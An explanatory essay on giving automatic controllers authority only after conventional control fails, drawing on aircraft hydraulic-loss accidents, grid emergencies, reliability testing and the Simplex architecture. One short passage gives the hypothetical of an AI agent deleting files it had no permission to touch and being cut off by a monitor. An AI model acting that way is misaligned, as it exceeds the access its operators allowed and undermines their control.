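# Giving AI systems authority only in emergencies, after conventional controls have failed

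## What emergency-only authority is

Emergency-only authority is permission for an automatic system to control a machine only after conventional control has failed in some defined way. Conventional control means pilots, operators and the fixed controllers that engineers designed beforehand. Control engineers call the controlled system the plant, which may be an aircraft, an electricity grid or a cloud service. In aviation, the idea comes in good part from a few accidents in which the flight controls stopped working and the crew had to improvise.

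### Two crews and their throttles

On 19 July 1989 United Airlines flight 232, a three-engined DC-10 with 296 people aboard, was cruising towards Chicago when the fan of its tail engine broke apart. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report, United Airlines Flight 232* (1990), the damage drained all three hydraulic systems, and after about a minute the control surfaces had no power. The aircraft was rolling into a descending right turn. The captain levelled the wings by reducing thrust on the left engine. For about the next forty minutes the crew controlled the aircraft with the throttles of the two wing engines, helped by an off-duty training pilot who had been sitting in first class.

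Thrust can steer an aircraft crudely. More power on one side swings the nose, and the sweep and upward angle of the wings then make the aircraft roll and turn. More power on both sides makes it climb. But the aircraft also tends to pitch slowly up and down in a motion called the phugoid, in which it dives, gains speed, climbs, loses speed and dives again, about once a minute in a large jet. A pilot with working elevators damps this motion without noticing. With throttles alone, a correction could take 20 to 40 seconds to work, so the crew could not fully correct anything that went wrong in the last half-minute before touchdown. The DC-10 reached the runway at Sioux City at about 215 knots, sinking at 1,620 feet a minute. The right wing dropped, and the aircraft cartwheeled and burned. The crash killed 112 people, including one who died a month later.

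Investigators then programmed a DC-10 simulator to behave like the damaged aircraft and asked airline captains, training pilots and production test pilots to land it. The pilots could control the speed, touchdown point, direction or sink rate one at a time, but almost never all at once. The National Transportation Safety Board called a landing at a chosen point and speed "a highly random event" and judged that crews could not be trained for it. It concluded that the aircraft could be flown, but that no crew could have landed it safely on a runway.

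Fourteen years later, a crew did land an aircraft that had lost all its hydraulics. In November 2003, a missile struck the left wing of a DHL Airbus A300 freighter at about 8,000 feet over Baghdad. Learmount reported in *Story emerges of how DHL crew controlled stricken A300 to a landing* that all three hydraulic systems emptied while both engines kept running. The crew experimented with thrust until they could hold a shallow descent, then lowered the landing gear by gravity, which steadied the aircraft at about 215 knots. They landed on the runway with a wing still on fire. The aircraft veered off into the sand, and the crew got out.

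They had some luck. AIN's *DHL crew saves A300B4 after SAM hit takeoff* (2007) repeats reports that the captain had recently attended a seminar featuring Al Haynes, the captain of United 232. The crew had also trimmed the aircraft for a steep, slow climb. Trim is the tail setting that fixes the speed at which an aircraft flies hands-off, and it stays in place when the hydraulics fail. But United 232's DC-10 came in to land at much the same speed, so trim alone does not explain why only the DHL crew landed safely.

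Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, credit such recoveries mostly to "very skilled and very lucky pilots" and hope that automatic control can reduce the need for both skill and luck. Burcham, Maine and colleagues (1996), in *Development and Flight Test of an Augmented Thrust-Only Flight Control System*, had already described software that flew the MD-11, a three-engined airliner, by thrust alone. The pilot set a flight path and a direction with the ordinary autopilot knobs, and the computer adjusted the thrust of the wing engines, using the measured pitch rate to damp the phugoid. On 29 August 1995, the MD-11 made the first landings of any transport aircraft controlled only by engine thrust, according to NASA's *MD-11 Propulsion Controlled Aircraft*.

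### Why grids leave even less time

United 232's crew had three-quarters of an hour. The operators of a failing power grid may have a minute or two.

In an alternating-current grid, all the generators turn in step, at a frequency of 50 cycles a second (50 hertz) in Europe. When customers draw more power than the generators supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls across the whole grid at once. When customers draw less, it rises. Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current, is more local. It depends heavily on reactive power, which flows back and forth to sustain electric and magnetic fields without doing useful work. Generators disconnect to protect themselves when frequency or voltage strays too far from normal. Each disconnection can push the remaining generators closer to disconnecting too, which is how a local fault becomes a cascade.

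The main remedies are blunt. Operators can cut off some customers so that the grid can keep serving the others, which is called load shedding. They can also disconnect generators when there is too much power in the wrong place. In islanding, which can be planned or unplanned, part of the grid separates from the rest and runs on its own generation.

All of this has to happen fast. *Adaptive Power System Emergency Control using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) cites the 2011 blackout in the south-western United States, which unfolded in 11 minutes, too quickly for operators to work out the causes and act. Some events in that blackout were less than five seconds apart, so *Convergence of AI, Physics, Computing, and Control for Intelligent Power System Control* (Huang, 2023) gives an emergency controller at most five seconds to find an answer.

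The Spanish and Portuguese grids collapsed even faster on 28 April 2025, in a cascade that lasted roughly 90 seconds, according to Digital Substation. Nearly 60 million people lost electricity, according to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026). In findings published by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, an expert panel blamed a combination of causes, including oscillations, gaps in voltage and reactive power control, and rapid generator disconnections. A control room cannot hold a discussion in 90 seconds, so whatever acts in that time must already have the authority to do so.

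### Trigger, takeover, limits, handback

Any design of this kind has four parts. The trigger is the rule for deciding that conventional control has failed. In the takeover, the emergency system gains command of particular controls. The limits restrict what it may do with those controls, and the handback returns authority to people or to the normal controller.

On the MD-11, the pilot triggered the thrust system by lowering a switch and pressing the autopilot button. Power grids use a numerical trigger. In continental Europe, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* (2017), a code for grid emergencies, sets the start of compulsory load shedding at 49 hertz and requires grid companies to avoid adding deliberate delay to the relays that carry it out. In incident response, the work of restoring a software service after a fault or an attack, a trigger might combine the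 two, requiring that the error rate has been high for five minutes and that the engineer on call has not answered. A person can weigh circumstances but has to be awake and present. A numerical trigger is fast, but a faulty sensor will also set it off, which would cause a false takeover, meaning one that happens although conventional control was still adequate.

An emergency takeover can give a system more authority than the normal automation ever had. The MD-11's engine computers ordinarily accept only small corrections from the flight computers, about 5 per cent either way, but for the thrust system the engine maker changed them to accept commands over the full range. On a power grid, relays take over by opening circuit breakers, which cuts off the customers those breakers supply. An automatic responder for a cloud service might gain the authority to withdraw the latest software release.

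The MD-11's designers capped the bank angle at 20 degrees and the commanded flight path at 10 degrees up or down. Grid operators in continental Europe must shed load in at least six steps, each no more than 10 per cent of national demand, for a total of 45 per cent by the time the frequency falls to 48 hertz. In Ireland, a much smaller system, the total is 60 per cent. The European Commission also lets operators activate only necessary measures. For the cloud service, the limit might be a short list of permitted repairs that excludes deleting data. A limit that makes a false takeover harmless may also stop the system from doing enough in a real emergency.

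On the MD-11, the pilot could restore normal throttle control at once by moving the throttles. Grid rules are stricter. When an operator disconnects large users to correct the frequency, they must stay off until they receive further instructions, because a rush to reconnect could cause the problem again. An automatic responder might keep its authority until an engineer has checked the repair and closed the incident. All these arrangements require a competent person to take back control, and in some emergencies no such person is available.

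### Operator loss and plant change

Such an emergency is an operator loss, in which the plant is intact but the person or controller in charge can no longer act. The Airbus A350 has a function for one cause, the loss of cabin pressure at altitude, when the pilots may pass out before they can descend. Airbus (2018) describes a system that alerts the crew when the pressure falls below a set limit, waits 15 seconds for a reaction, and then has the autopilot take the aircraft down to breathable air. According to Airbus' *Safety Innovation #9* (2023), the crew can also start the descent by pressing a button and extending the speed brakes, and the automatic manoeuvre avoids high terrain. Emergency Autoland, which lands a light aircraft after its pilot collapses, also depends on the aircraft still flying normally.

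That assumption makes testing possible. Engineers tested the whole function on the ground by linking Airbus's autopilot test bench in Toulouse with its cabin-pressure facility in Hamburg in real time. Because losing cabin pressure does not change how an aircraft responds to its controls, they knew what aircraft behavior to test against.

The other case is plant change, where damage or failure has altered how the plant responds to commands, as on United 232 and over Baghdad. There is no complete list of the ways an aircraft can break, and people leave some failures off the lists they do have. The DC-10's manufacturer, the US aviation regulator and the airline had all considered a total loss of hydraulic control too unlikely to require a procedure.

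A less obvious difficulty is that effects too small to notice in normal operation can matter when the backup is the only control left. Burcham and Maine describe a case in *Flight Test of a Propulsion Controlled Aircraft System on the NASA F-15*, which used an undamaged fighter. In the simulator, after some practice, pilots landed on throttles alone every time. In the air, the pilot rated the chance of a safe landing at zero. The team then flew small throttle changes and compared the response with the simulation. When the pilot cut the throttles to idle, the nose first went up when it should have gone down. The cause was air entering the engine inlets, which pushes slightly on the airframe. Simulations often leave this effect out because it is so small and a pilot with working control surfaces can easily correct for it, but it mattered when thrust was the only control. Adding it to the simulation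 greatly improved the match with the flight data, and the engineers redesigned the controller.

So an excellent simulation of normal flight had been a poor guide to abnormal flight, even though the aircraft was undamaged and the team could fly again the next day to take more measurements. The crew of a damaged aircraft gets only one flight. Engineers can still prepare for some plant changes. NASA's engineers could turn off the MD-11's hydraulics to test a thrust controller, which can work without information about which pipe burst. But engineers can rehearse only the damage that somebody has thought of, and a rehearsal in simulation is reliable only if the model is accurate.

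Grid emergencies mostly involve plant change, because once several lines and power stations have dropped out, the network is no longer the one operators studied. Software emergencies can involve either an unavailable operator or plant change. An engineer may be asleep while every repair command still works, or an intruder may have altered the system so that an unhealthy machine shows as healthy.

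### Fixed rules, adaptation and learning

The automation that takes over can be of three quite different kinds, and it is easy to blur them under the word "AI".

Fixed-rule automation follows rules its designers set in advance. Most emergency systems in service today work this way. The A350's descent function uses a pressure limit and a 15-second timer, and a load-shedding relay opens a breaker when the grid's frequency falls to a set level. The evidence is clearest for grids, where Huang and colleagues found that emergency controls mostly ran in a "set-and-forget" mode, using settings that engineers had chosen in advance based on a few typical scenarios. The MD-11's thrust controller was also fixed-rule automation, because it reacted continuously to measurements but did not change the formula it used.

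An adaptive controller changes its own parameters during operation to reduce the errors it measures. Bomben and colleagues tested one on a modified F-15. The flight computer held a model of how an undamaged aircraft should respond to the stick. When the real aircraft responded differently, a neural network adjusted its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the difference shrank. It needed no information about what had broken. The engineers did not fully trust the network, so they capped the size of its weights and made it ignore small errors to prevent constant adjustments. A limiter held back only commands that were both fast and large, and disconnected the system if these persisted. The pilot could switch the system off in three ways.

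A learned controller gets its behaviour from training on data or simulation, usually before it controls the plant. (The F-15's network also learned, but in flight and from its current errors, which makes it adaptive in the sense used here.) Huang and colleagues used deep reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions on a simulated grid, receives a score that penalises both unsafe conditions and costly interventions such as load shedding, and over many trials adjusts a neural network towards the actions that score well. In use, the network maps measurements directly to an action. This approach is attractive for emergencies because real blackouts are too rare to learn from, while a simulator can produce thousands. The objection is that the simulator may be wrong, as the F-15's inlets showed. A controller trained in that first simulator would have learned to land an aircraft that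 behaved differently from the real one. Huang, who develops learned controllers, lists security and adaptability among their open problems, but also criticises hand-written rules as slow to develop and unable to adapt.

Keeping a learned controller for emergencies also makes the less trusted controller the backup. This reverses the Simplex architecture, a familiar safety arrangement in which a simple, trusted controller backs up a complex, less trusted one.

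### Two meanings of "AI incident response"

In software, the term "AI incident response" is also ambiguous. It can mean AI that responds to incidents, such as a program built on a language model that reads the logs of a failing service, works out a cause and applies a repair. It can also mean the automatic response to incidents that AI has caused. For example, a monitor might detect an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) deleting files that it had no permission to touch, and revoke its access.

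In the repair case, the AI holds the emergency authority, and the triggers and limits described above apply to it. When an AI agent is the source of the trouble, it is part of the system being controlled, and emergency authority may belong to a one-line rule that involves no AI. The two cases overlap when one AI system can shut down another. A mistake by either system could then start a false takeover, since the agent may really have misbehaved or the system watching it may have misread harmless work.

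## The arithmetic of a controller that is rarely used

A system with emergency-only authority will sometimes take over when it shouldn't. Whether that risk is acceptable depends mostly on what would have happened without the system. Practised pilots in a simulator could almost never land United 232's DC-10 safely. A controller that landed it two times in three would have been a great improvement, although no airline would tolerate it on an ordinary flight.

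Littlewood and Strigini (1993) make the same point about robotic surgery in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Human surgeons have a high enough failure rate that a moderately dependable robot would often lower the risk, partly by operating where a person could not. The relaxed reliability target for Emergency Autoland rests on similar reasoning.

### Rescues and false takeovers

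The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it counts only the emergencies. To include the false takeovers, write the net benefit per hour of operation as

f × d × (s₁ − s₀) − a × h

Here f is the rate at which conventional control fails, and d is the chance that the trigger detects the failure. The chance of survival is s₀ without the emergency system and s₁ with it. False takeovers happen at a rate a, and each has a chance h of causing a loss. The system prevents losses at a rate of f·d·(s₁ − s₀) and causes them at a rate of a·h.

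Suppose conventional control fails once in a million flight hours (f = 10⁻⁶) and the trigger detects nine failures in ten (d = 0.9). Crews on their own would survive one failure in ten (s₀ = 0.1), and the emergency system raises this to seven in ten (s₁ = 0.7). False takeovers happen once in 100,000 hours (a = 10⁻⁵). These numbers are invented, but they are easy to apply to a fleet that flies ten million hours.

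Over ten million hours, the fleet has ten real failures, and the trigger catches nine. On average, crews alone would save 0.9 of those nine aircraft and the system saves 6.3, a gain of 5.4. The system also takes control 100 times when nothing is seriously wrong. If one in a hundred of these false takeovers ends in a crash (h = 0.01), the system causes one crash and is well worth having. If one in ten does (h = 0.1), it causes ten crashes, more than the 5.4 it prevents. The break-even is h = 0.054, a little more than one in twenty.

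Only 9 of the 109 takeovers, about 8 per cent, are genuine. Even at one in 100,000 hours, false alarms are ten times as common as emergencies.

Changing one or two of the numbers gives a feel for which of them matter. The figures are again for ten million flight hours.

| Version of the example | Aircraft saved | Aircraft lost to false takeovers | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, h = 0.01 | 5.4 | 1 | +4.4 |
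| Original, h = 0.1 | 5.4 | 10 | −4.6 |
| h = 0.1, controller survives every emergency (s₁ = 1) | 8.1 | 10 | −1.9 |
| h = 0.1, stricter trigger (d = 0.6, a = 10⁻⁶) | 3.6 | 1 | +2.6 |
| h = 0.01, crews usually cope alone (s₀ = 0.65) | 0.45 | 1 | −0.55 |

With h at 0.1, even a perfect controller does more harm than good. A stricter trigger, which misses four emergencies in ten but goes off falsely a tenth as often, makes the original mediocre controller worthwhile. So a designer may do better to spend money on the trigger than on a better controller. When false takeovers are mostly harmless, even a fairly poor controller can be worthwhile. At h = 0.01, it does more good than harm once survival passes about 21 per cent.

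The crew's own chance of landing safely, s₀, matters just as much. The DHL crew over Baghdad landed without such a system, and there is little to gain by taking over from crews who would have managed anyway. This is also the arithmetic reason for waiting until conventional control has failed, since an earlier trigger includes more cases where s₀ is still high.

The formula treats h as a constant, which is too generous. False takeovers tend to come at bad moments, because strange situations produce strange sensor readings. In May 1997 an American Airlines A300 was stalling repeatedly when its monitoring software classed the real but violent roll rates as faulty data and reset part of the electronics, which blanked the pilots' instrument displays for a while in the middle of the recovery. An average h measured in calm flight would have missed this. The value of h also depends on how strongly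 the system acts and how easily the crew can stop it, as Boeing found with MCAS, the automatic trim function that a single bad sensor could set off on the 737 MAX. The MD-11's thrust controller was much safer in this respect, since the pilot could cancel it by moving the throttles.

Measuring a and d is hard. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. They show that a log which records that the monitor was wrong, but not whether it intervened needlessly or missed a danger, can support dangerously optimistic claims even when an analyst tries to use it cautiously. Needless interventions raise a and missed dangers lower d, and their consequences can differ enormously.

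An intervention that ends well may also have been unnecessary. If the car brakes and nobody is hurt, analysts must reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, as Salako and Muhammad note, and that reconstruction depends on a model. The same is true when an aircraft lands safely after a takeover, and an enthusiastic operator could easily count an unnecessary takeover as a rescue.

### What clean tests can support

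The controller's own reliability is easier to test if the target is modest. Suppose it fails in a fraction p of emergencies. The chance that it passes n independent trials in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5 per cent for some value of p, passing them all is good evidence that the true failure rate is lower than p. For small p, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.

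A controller that failed one time in ten would pass 29 trials in a row only 4.7 per cent of the time, so 29 clean trials support a failure chance below 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives round numbers of 30 clean trials for one in ten, 300 for one in a hundred and 3,000 for one in a thousand. For 99 per cent confidence, the numbers are about half as large again. The controller in the worked example needs to fail no more than 30 per cent of the time, which nine clean trials would support with 95 per cent confidence.

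Real controllers sometimes fail their trials. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, points out that AI systems fail in operation, whereas established methods of this kind assumed a record without failures. One failure does not rule out a modest claim, but it raises the number of trials needed for the 10 per cent limit from 29 to 46.

Littlewood and Strigini argue against repairing a fault and continuing the earlier count, because a repair can introduce a new fault and there is no bound on how bad that fault might be. Confidence in the repaired program has to come from running it for a long time without trouble. This applies even more strongly to a learned controller, since retraining can change every weight in the network, while a repair to conventional code may change only the few lines that caused the failure.

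Very low failure rates are much harder to demonstrate by testing. The usual requirement for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that even this rate leaves about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems. By the 3/n rule, a test to demonstrate this rate would need three billion hours without a failure.

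Butler and Finelli work through a similar case in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would run, on average, for about ten billion hours, or over a million years, before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait for the first failure to 114 years.

Finding and fixing faults can take far too long to bring a program's failure rate down to the target. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on a small test program whose failure rate fell with each repair. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini describe the general difficulty in terms of betting odds. Someone who begins with no opinion about a program and sees it run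 for 1,000 hours without failing can justify only even odds that it will last another 1,000.

An emergency-only controller seems to need far less testing because emergencies are rare. If conventional control fails once in a million hours and the backup then fails one time in ten, both fail together once in ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. If the conventional failure rate is already known from fleet records, about 30 successful trials of the backup go a long way towards supporting that combined rate. Testing the combined system directly would take about 30 million failure-free hours.

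Butler and Finelli accept the principle. If a system has to act only once a month and testers can try it ten times a second, they could show a one-in-a-billion failure chance in about 16 days. But Butler and Finelli doubt that many real systems are like this. Systems that rarely act usually take longer over each action, and somebody has to check whether each answer was right. A simulated emergency landing takes minutes, although many simulators can run at once. For a target of 10 per cent, the extra time hardly matters, which is much of the appeal of modest targets.

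The trigger runs all the time, so the rarity of emergencies does not reduce its chances of making a mistake. If it checks its sensors ten times a second, it makes 36,000 decisions an hour. To keep false takeovers to one in 100,000 hours, it can make only about three wrong decisions in ten billion. On Ladkin and Littlewood's figures, testing for that rate takes 300,000 hours without a false takeover.

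In one year of normal operation, a hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours could collect the hours needed to test the trigger, with it running but disconnected from the controls. Disconnecting it also removes the doubt about what would have happened otherwise, because, as Salako and Muhammad observe, when a monitor's output has no effect on events, what happens next shows whether the output was right. Testing the controller requires emergencies, however, and an airline could fly for years without one.

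### Safety functions that sit idle

Chemical plants have long had equipment that sits idle for years until an emergency, such as a valve that must close when the pressure rises too far. IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, rates functions that act only when something else goes wrong differently from those that work continuously. It uses their probability of failure on demand, where a demand is an event that requires the function to act. Littlewood and Strigini also recommend this measure for systems such as a reactor's emergency shutdown. According to *How to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs) classified as high-demand mode* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025), the related process-industry standard, IEC 61511, classifies a function as low-demand if it faces no more than one demand a year.

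IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels. According to *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, the lowest level requires a low-demand function to fail dangerously in fewer than one demand in ten, and the highest in fewer than one in 10,000. For functions that work continuously or often, the corresponding limits are 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. The two scales roughly agree, since a function that faces one demand a year and fails one time in ten will fail about once in 88,000 hours, which is close to the 10⁻⁵ limit. Showing that a low-demand function meets the lowest level takes about thirty trials without a dangerous failure, if the trials are fair.

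How often a backup may fail when needed depends on how often emergencies occur. Lundteigen and colleagues multiply the demand rate by the probability of failure on demand to get the rate of accidents before any further protection. In their example, a valve must open to release gas from a drum, with a mechanical device as further protection if it doesn't. The valve system may fail once in 200 demands if there are two demands a year, but only once in 2,000 if there are 20. A trigger that activates too readily therefore does a second kind of harm, because each extra takeover is another chance for the backup to fail.

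Idle equipment can also break without anyone noticing. According to HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the longer a safety system sits, the more likely it is to contain a dangerous fault that its automatic self-checks have missed. Proof tests are meant to find such faults before an emergency. The chance of failure is low just after a good test and any repair, then climbs until the next test, so a graph of it over the years looks like the teeth of a saw.

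If hidden faults appear at a steady rate λ and engineers test every T years, an emergency will on average come halfway between two tests. The average chance that the system is already broken is therefore about λT/2. If a backup develops hidden faults at a rate of 1 per cent a year and nobody tests it for 20 years, its average chance of failure from this cause alone is about 10 per cent. That would equal the maximum allowed at the lowest integrity level, however well the controller performed when it was new.

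Tests often cover only part of the system, and repeating them more often helps little beyond a certain point. HSE's *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example* uses made-up figures for a valve with a dangerous failure rate of 0.016 a year. With a full test every four years, the valve's average chance of failing when needed is 0.032. Also moving it partway every three months finds some of the faults, such as sticking, and lowers that chance to 0.015. Moving it partway every hour would lower the chance only to 0.014, because the remaining faults show up only in the full test.

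Testing also cannot find some faults. HSE mentions canisters for suppressing explosions, which a test would use up. IEC 61508 includes failures caused by the demand itself, which proof tests cannot detect in advance. Testing also wears equipment out. When Lundteigen and colleagues made the tolerable accident rate ten times stricter in their example, the formula required almost daily tests at 20 demands a year, which they thought unrealistic. They suggest giving some credit for successful responses to real demands, since these also test the function.

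*IEC 61508 Modes of Operation* argues that statistics can apply to software failures, because the inputs that trigger them may arrive at random. Some engineers argue otherwise, because software does not wear out or stick and the same input always produces the same failure. IEC 61508 classes every software failure as systematic for this second reason. The document also finds a gap in the standard's measure, the average probability of failure on demand. This measure covers the time when a function is unavailable, but a controller that is running normally and chooses the wrong action is available. Software that restarts between demands could therefore have an official figure of zero and still give wrong answers.

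A proof test of a learned controller can confirm that the computer has power, that its sensors read correctly and that its commands reach the engines, but only something close to a real emergency can reveal a bad decision. Ladkin and Littlewood add that IEC 61508 recommends software development methods instead of requiring anyone to demonstrate that the software is as reliable as its safety function needs it to be.

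Software can also become outdated because everything around it changes. *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, an article from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, describes an outage of around 2001. Amazon's shopping website had begun to show delivery speeds, and each web server kept them in a cache, a temporary local store. If a cache failed, the server would query the main database directly. This backup worked for months. Then the caches all failed at about the same time, every server queried the database at once, and the database locked up. This took down the whole website and Amazon's warehouses worldwide, which used the same database. Without the backup, the cache failure would only have stopped customers from seeing delivery speeds.

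AWS concludes that engineers should mostly avoid backups of this kind and make the main system more reliable. If they need a backup, they should use it regularly in production so that they find its faults before an emergency. This is sensible for a website but hard to apply to emergency-only authority, because regular use gives the backup control in normal operation, which these designs are meant to prevent. An airline, for example, is unlikely to let an experimental controller for damaged aircraft fly routine passenger flights.

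### Emergencies that nobody tested

The 3/n rule holds only if the trials resemble the real emergencies. Suppose that 29 clean trials have put a controller's failure chance below 10 per cent, but that 30 per cent of real emergencies are of a kind that nobody tested. If the controller fails in all of those, the limit rises to 0.7 × 10 per cent plus 30 per cent, or 37 per cent. Even 30,000 trials of the familiar kinds would leave the limit just over 30 per cent, for the same reason that hourly tests did so little for HSE's valve.

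In the worked example, this does surprisingly little to weaken the case for having the system. If survival falls to 63 per cent, the system still saves about 4.8 aircraft in ten million hours, against one lost to false takeovers when h is 0.01. But the claim of 10 per cent no longer holds, which undermines any decision that relied on it, such as letting the system take over earlier, while the crew still has a fair chance.

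The assumption of 30 per cent is arbitrary. The true share may be small for operator loss, where the aircraft still flies as it did in the tests, but nobody knows the share for plant change. Real emergencies are also more complicated than test scenarios. *Emergency and Abnormal Situations* (Burian and Barshi, 2003) reviewed reports of in-flight emergencies and found many complications.

Ladkin and Littlewood are stricter still about what counts as representative. They require the distribution of inputs in future use to be identical to the one in the test record. They give the example of software that stops doing its normal job and enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. If that combination never appeared in the records but occasionally appears in the new use, the program will occasionally fail, although the two sets of inputs differ at only one point.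 A strict reading of this condition would rule out nearly every test of a damage controller. A looser reading is probably unavoidable, but then the 95 per cent confidence applies only to the test conditions, and extending it to any others is a matter of judgement.

### When the backup fails too

Multiplying the chance of a conventional failure by the chance of a backup failure is valid only if the two are unrelated. Suppose a backup fails in 1 per cent of trials, but 20 per cent of conventional failures come from faulty sensors that the backup also uses. The backup fails in all of those cases and in 1 per cent of the rest, so its chance of failing when needed is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01, or about 21 per cent. Making it ten times more reliable in the other cases would reduce this only to about 20 per cent, while giving it its own sensors would help far more.

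Shared weaknesses of this sort can be very hard to see. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer had deliberately tried to avoid any dependence on satellite navigation signals, and assured the assessors that it had none. The assessors found the dependence because somebody thought to bring a jammer. Soon after they switched it on, the software stopped working properly.

Separately written programs can fail together even without a shared sensor or signal. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini attribute part of this to the difficulty of the inputs. If one version gets an input wrong, the input is probably a hard one, so another version is more likely to get it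 wrong too.

Good test results cannot show that very reliable systems fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together about once in ten billion hours. Suppose they actually fail together once in ten million hours. Testers could run them for a hundred years, most likely see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that the failures were independent.

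The hard-input problem affects emergency-only authority because the backup faces only the cases that conventional control could not handle. When a pilot faints, the cause is unrelated to how hard the aircraft is to fly, so the backup gets an ordinary landing. But if a skilled crew or a well-designed autopilot loses control of a damaged aircraft, the damage is probably severe and the landing unusually difficult. A test on randomly chosen damage would overstate s₁ because it would include many milder cases that the crew could have managed.

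The standard remedies are to use different technology for the backup, give it its own power and other supplies, and keep it physically separate. HSE recommends all three. They work well against a shared sensor or power supply, but help less when the backup must fly the same aircraft, with the same damaged wing, as the pilot.

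## Should the untested controller be the backup or the thing backed up?

The usual answer is the Simplex architecture, which keeps the trusted controller in reserve. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a 2001 paper by Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, is the best-known account of it. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes Simplex as a general method for combining two algorithms so that the pair is as safe as one and as capable as the other.

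Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting example. Suppose engineers can prove a slow sorting program correct but not a fast one. They run the fast program first, letting it rearrange the list but not add, delete or change items. A short routine then reads through the result once. If the list is in order and arrived on time, they use it. Otherwise, the slow program sorts the list. The output is always right, however bad the fast program is, and Sha notes that even a person could do the fast sorting.

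Controlling a machine is harder, because there is often no way to tell whether a command is correct. Sha's solution is to check what state each command would leave the machine in and reject only the commands that might make it unstable.

### One more step, then the safe controller

A Simplex system has an advanced controller, which performs well but isn't fully verified, and a baseline controller, which is simple and verified. A verified decision module chooses between them using a recoverable set, the set of states (positions, speeds and so on) from which the baseline controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely.

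In every control cycle, the advanced controller proposes a command. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) explains that the decision module then works out whether the machine would stay safe if the advanced controller ran for one more interval and the baseline controller ran from then on. If so, the command goes ahead. Otherwise, the baseline controller takes over immediately, while it can still keep the machine safe.

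Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Boeing developed the normal flight-control software specially for it, but the secondary controller uses control laws from the 747, which had over 25 years of service behind them. The new software should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the old laws can handle.

The edge of the recoverable set is easiest to compute for a vehicle that only has to stop. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, use a small rover whose baseline controller first brakes as hard as it can. From a speed v, with a maximum deceleration a, the rover stops in a distance of

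v² / 2a

The rover's top speed is 0.8 metres a second and its maximum deceleration is 1.6 metres per second squared, so it can stop from top speed in 0.2 metres. It must also stay 0.2 metres away from obstacles, plus a centimetre for anything that sticks out between two sensor beams. At top speed, it is therefore in the recoverable set only if the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 metres away. At half speed it stops in 5 centimetres, and the limit falls to 0.26 metres.

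The decision module has to act slightly before the limit because it chooses only every tenth of a second, and the rover can travel 8 centimetres in that time. If a wall is 0.50 metres ahead, another tenth of a second at full speed would leave 0.42 metres, so the advanced controller can continue. At 0.45 metres, it would leave only 0.37, so the rover must brake now.

An aircraft has many more variables. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, point out that engineers have a standard method for computing the set when the machine's equations and safety limits are linear, but no direct one otherwise. They therefore approximate the set. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, explain that an estimate that is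 too large is unsafe, while one that is too small makes the baseline controller take over too early and wastes the advanced controller's abilities.

### The case for the usual order

Simplex is attractive mainly because the learned controller's mistakes do little harm. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The learned controller supplies the skill but can act on the machine only while the checks allow it. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) makes the same case for industry. A learned component may still behave unexpectedly, but the architecture around it keeps that behavior from affecting safety.

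The aviation standard *ASTM F3269-21* applies the idea to aircraft and calls it run-time assurance. A safety monitor watches either an unverified "complex function", such as a learned autopilot, or the aircraft's behavior under it. When the monitor detects trouble, it disconnects the function and starts a trusted recovery function. The standard grew out of work at NASA, whose slides report the US aviation regulator's reaction as "you have found the golden ring for certifying autonomy".

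*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains the reasoning behind the standard's current edition. The monitor, the switch and the recovery function must all meet the assurance level that the complex function's job would normally require. If the job is critical to safety, they need the highest level, although the complex function itself does not. The standard also requires a monitor that can detect the complex function's misbehaviour, and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe, at every operating point where the complex function may act. If either is missing, the designers must supply it or forbid operation at that point.

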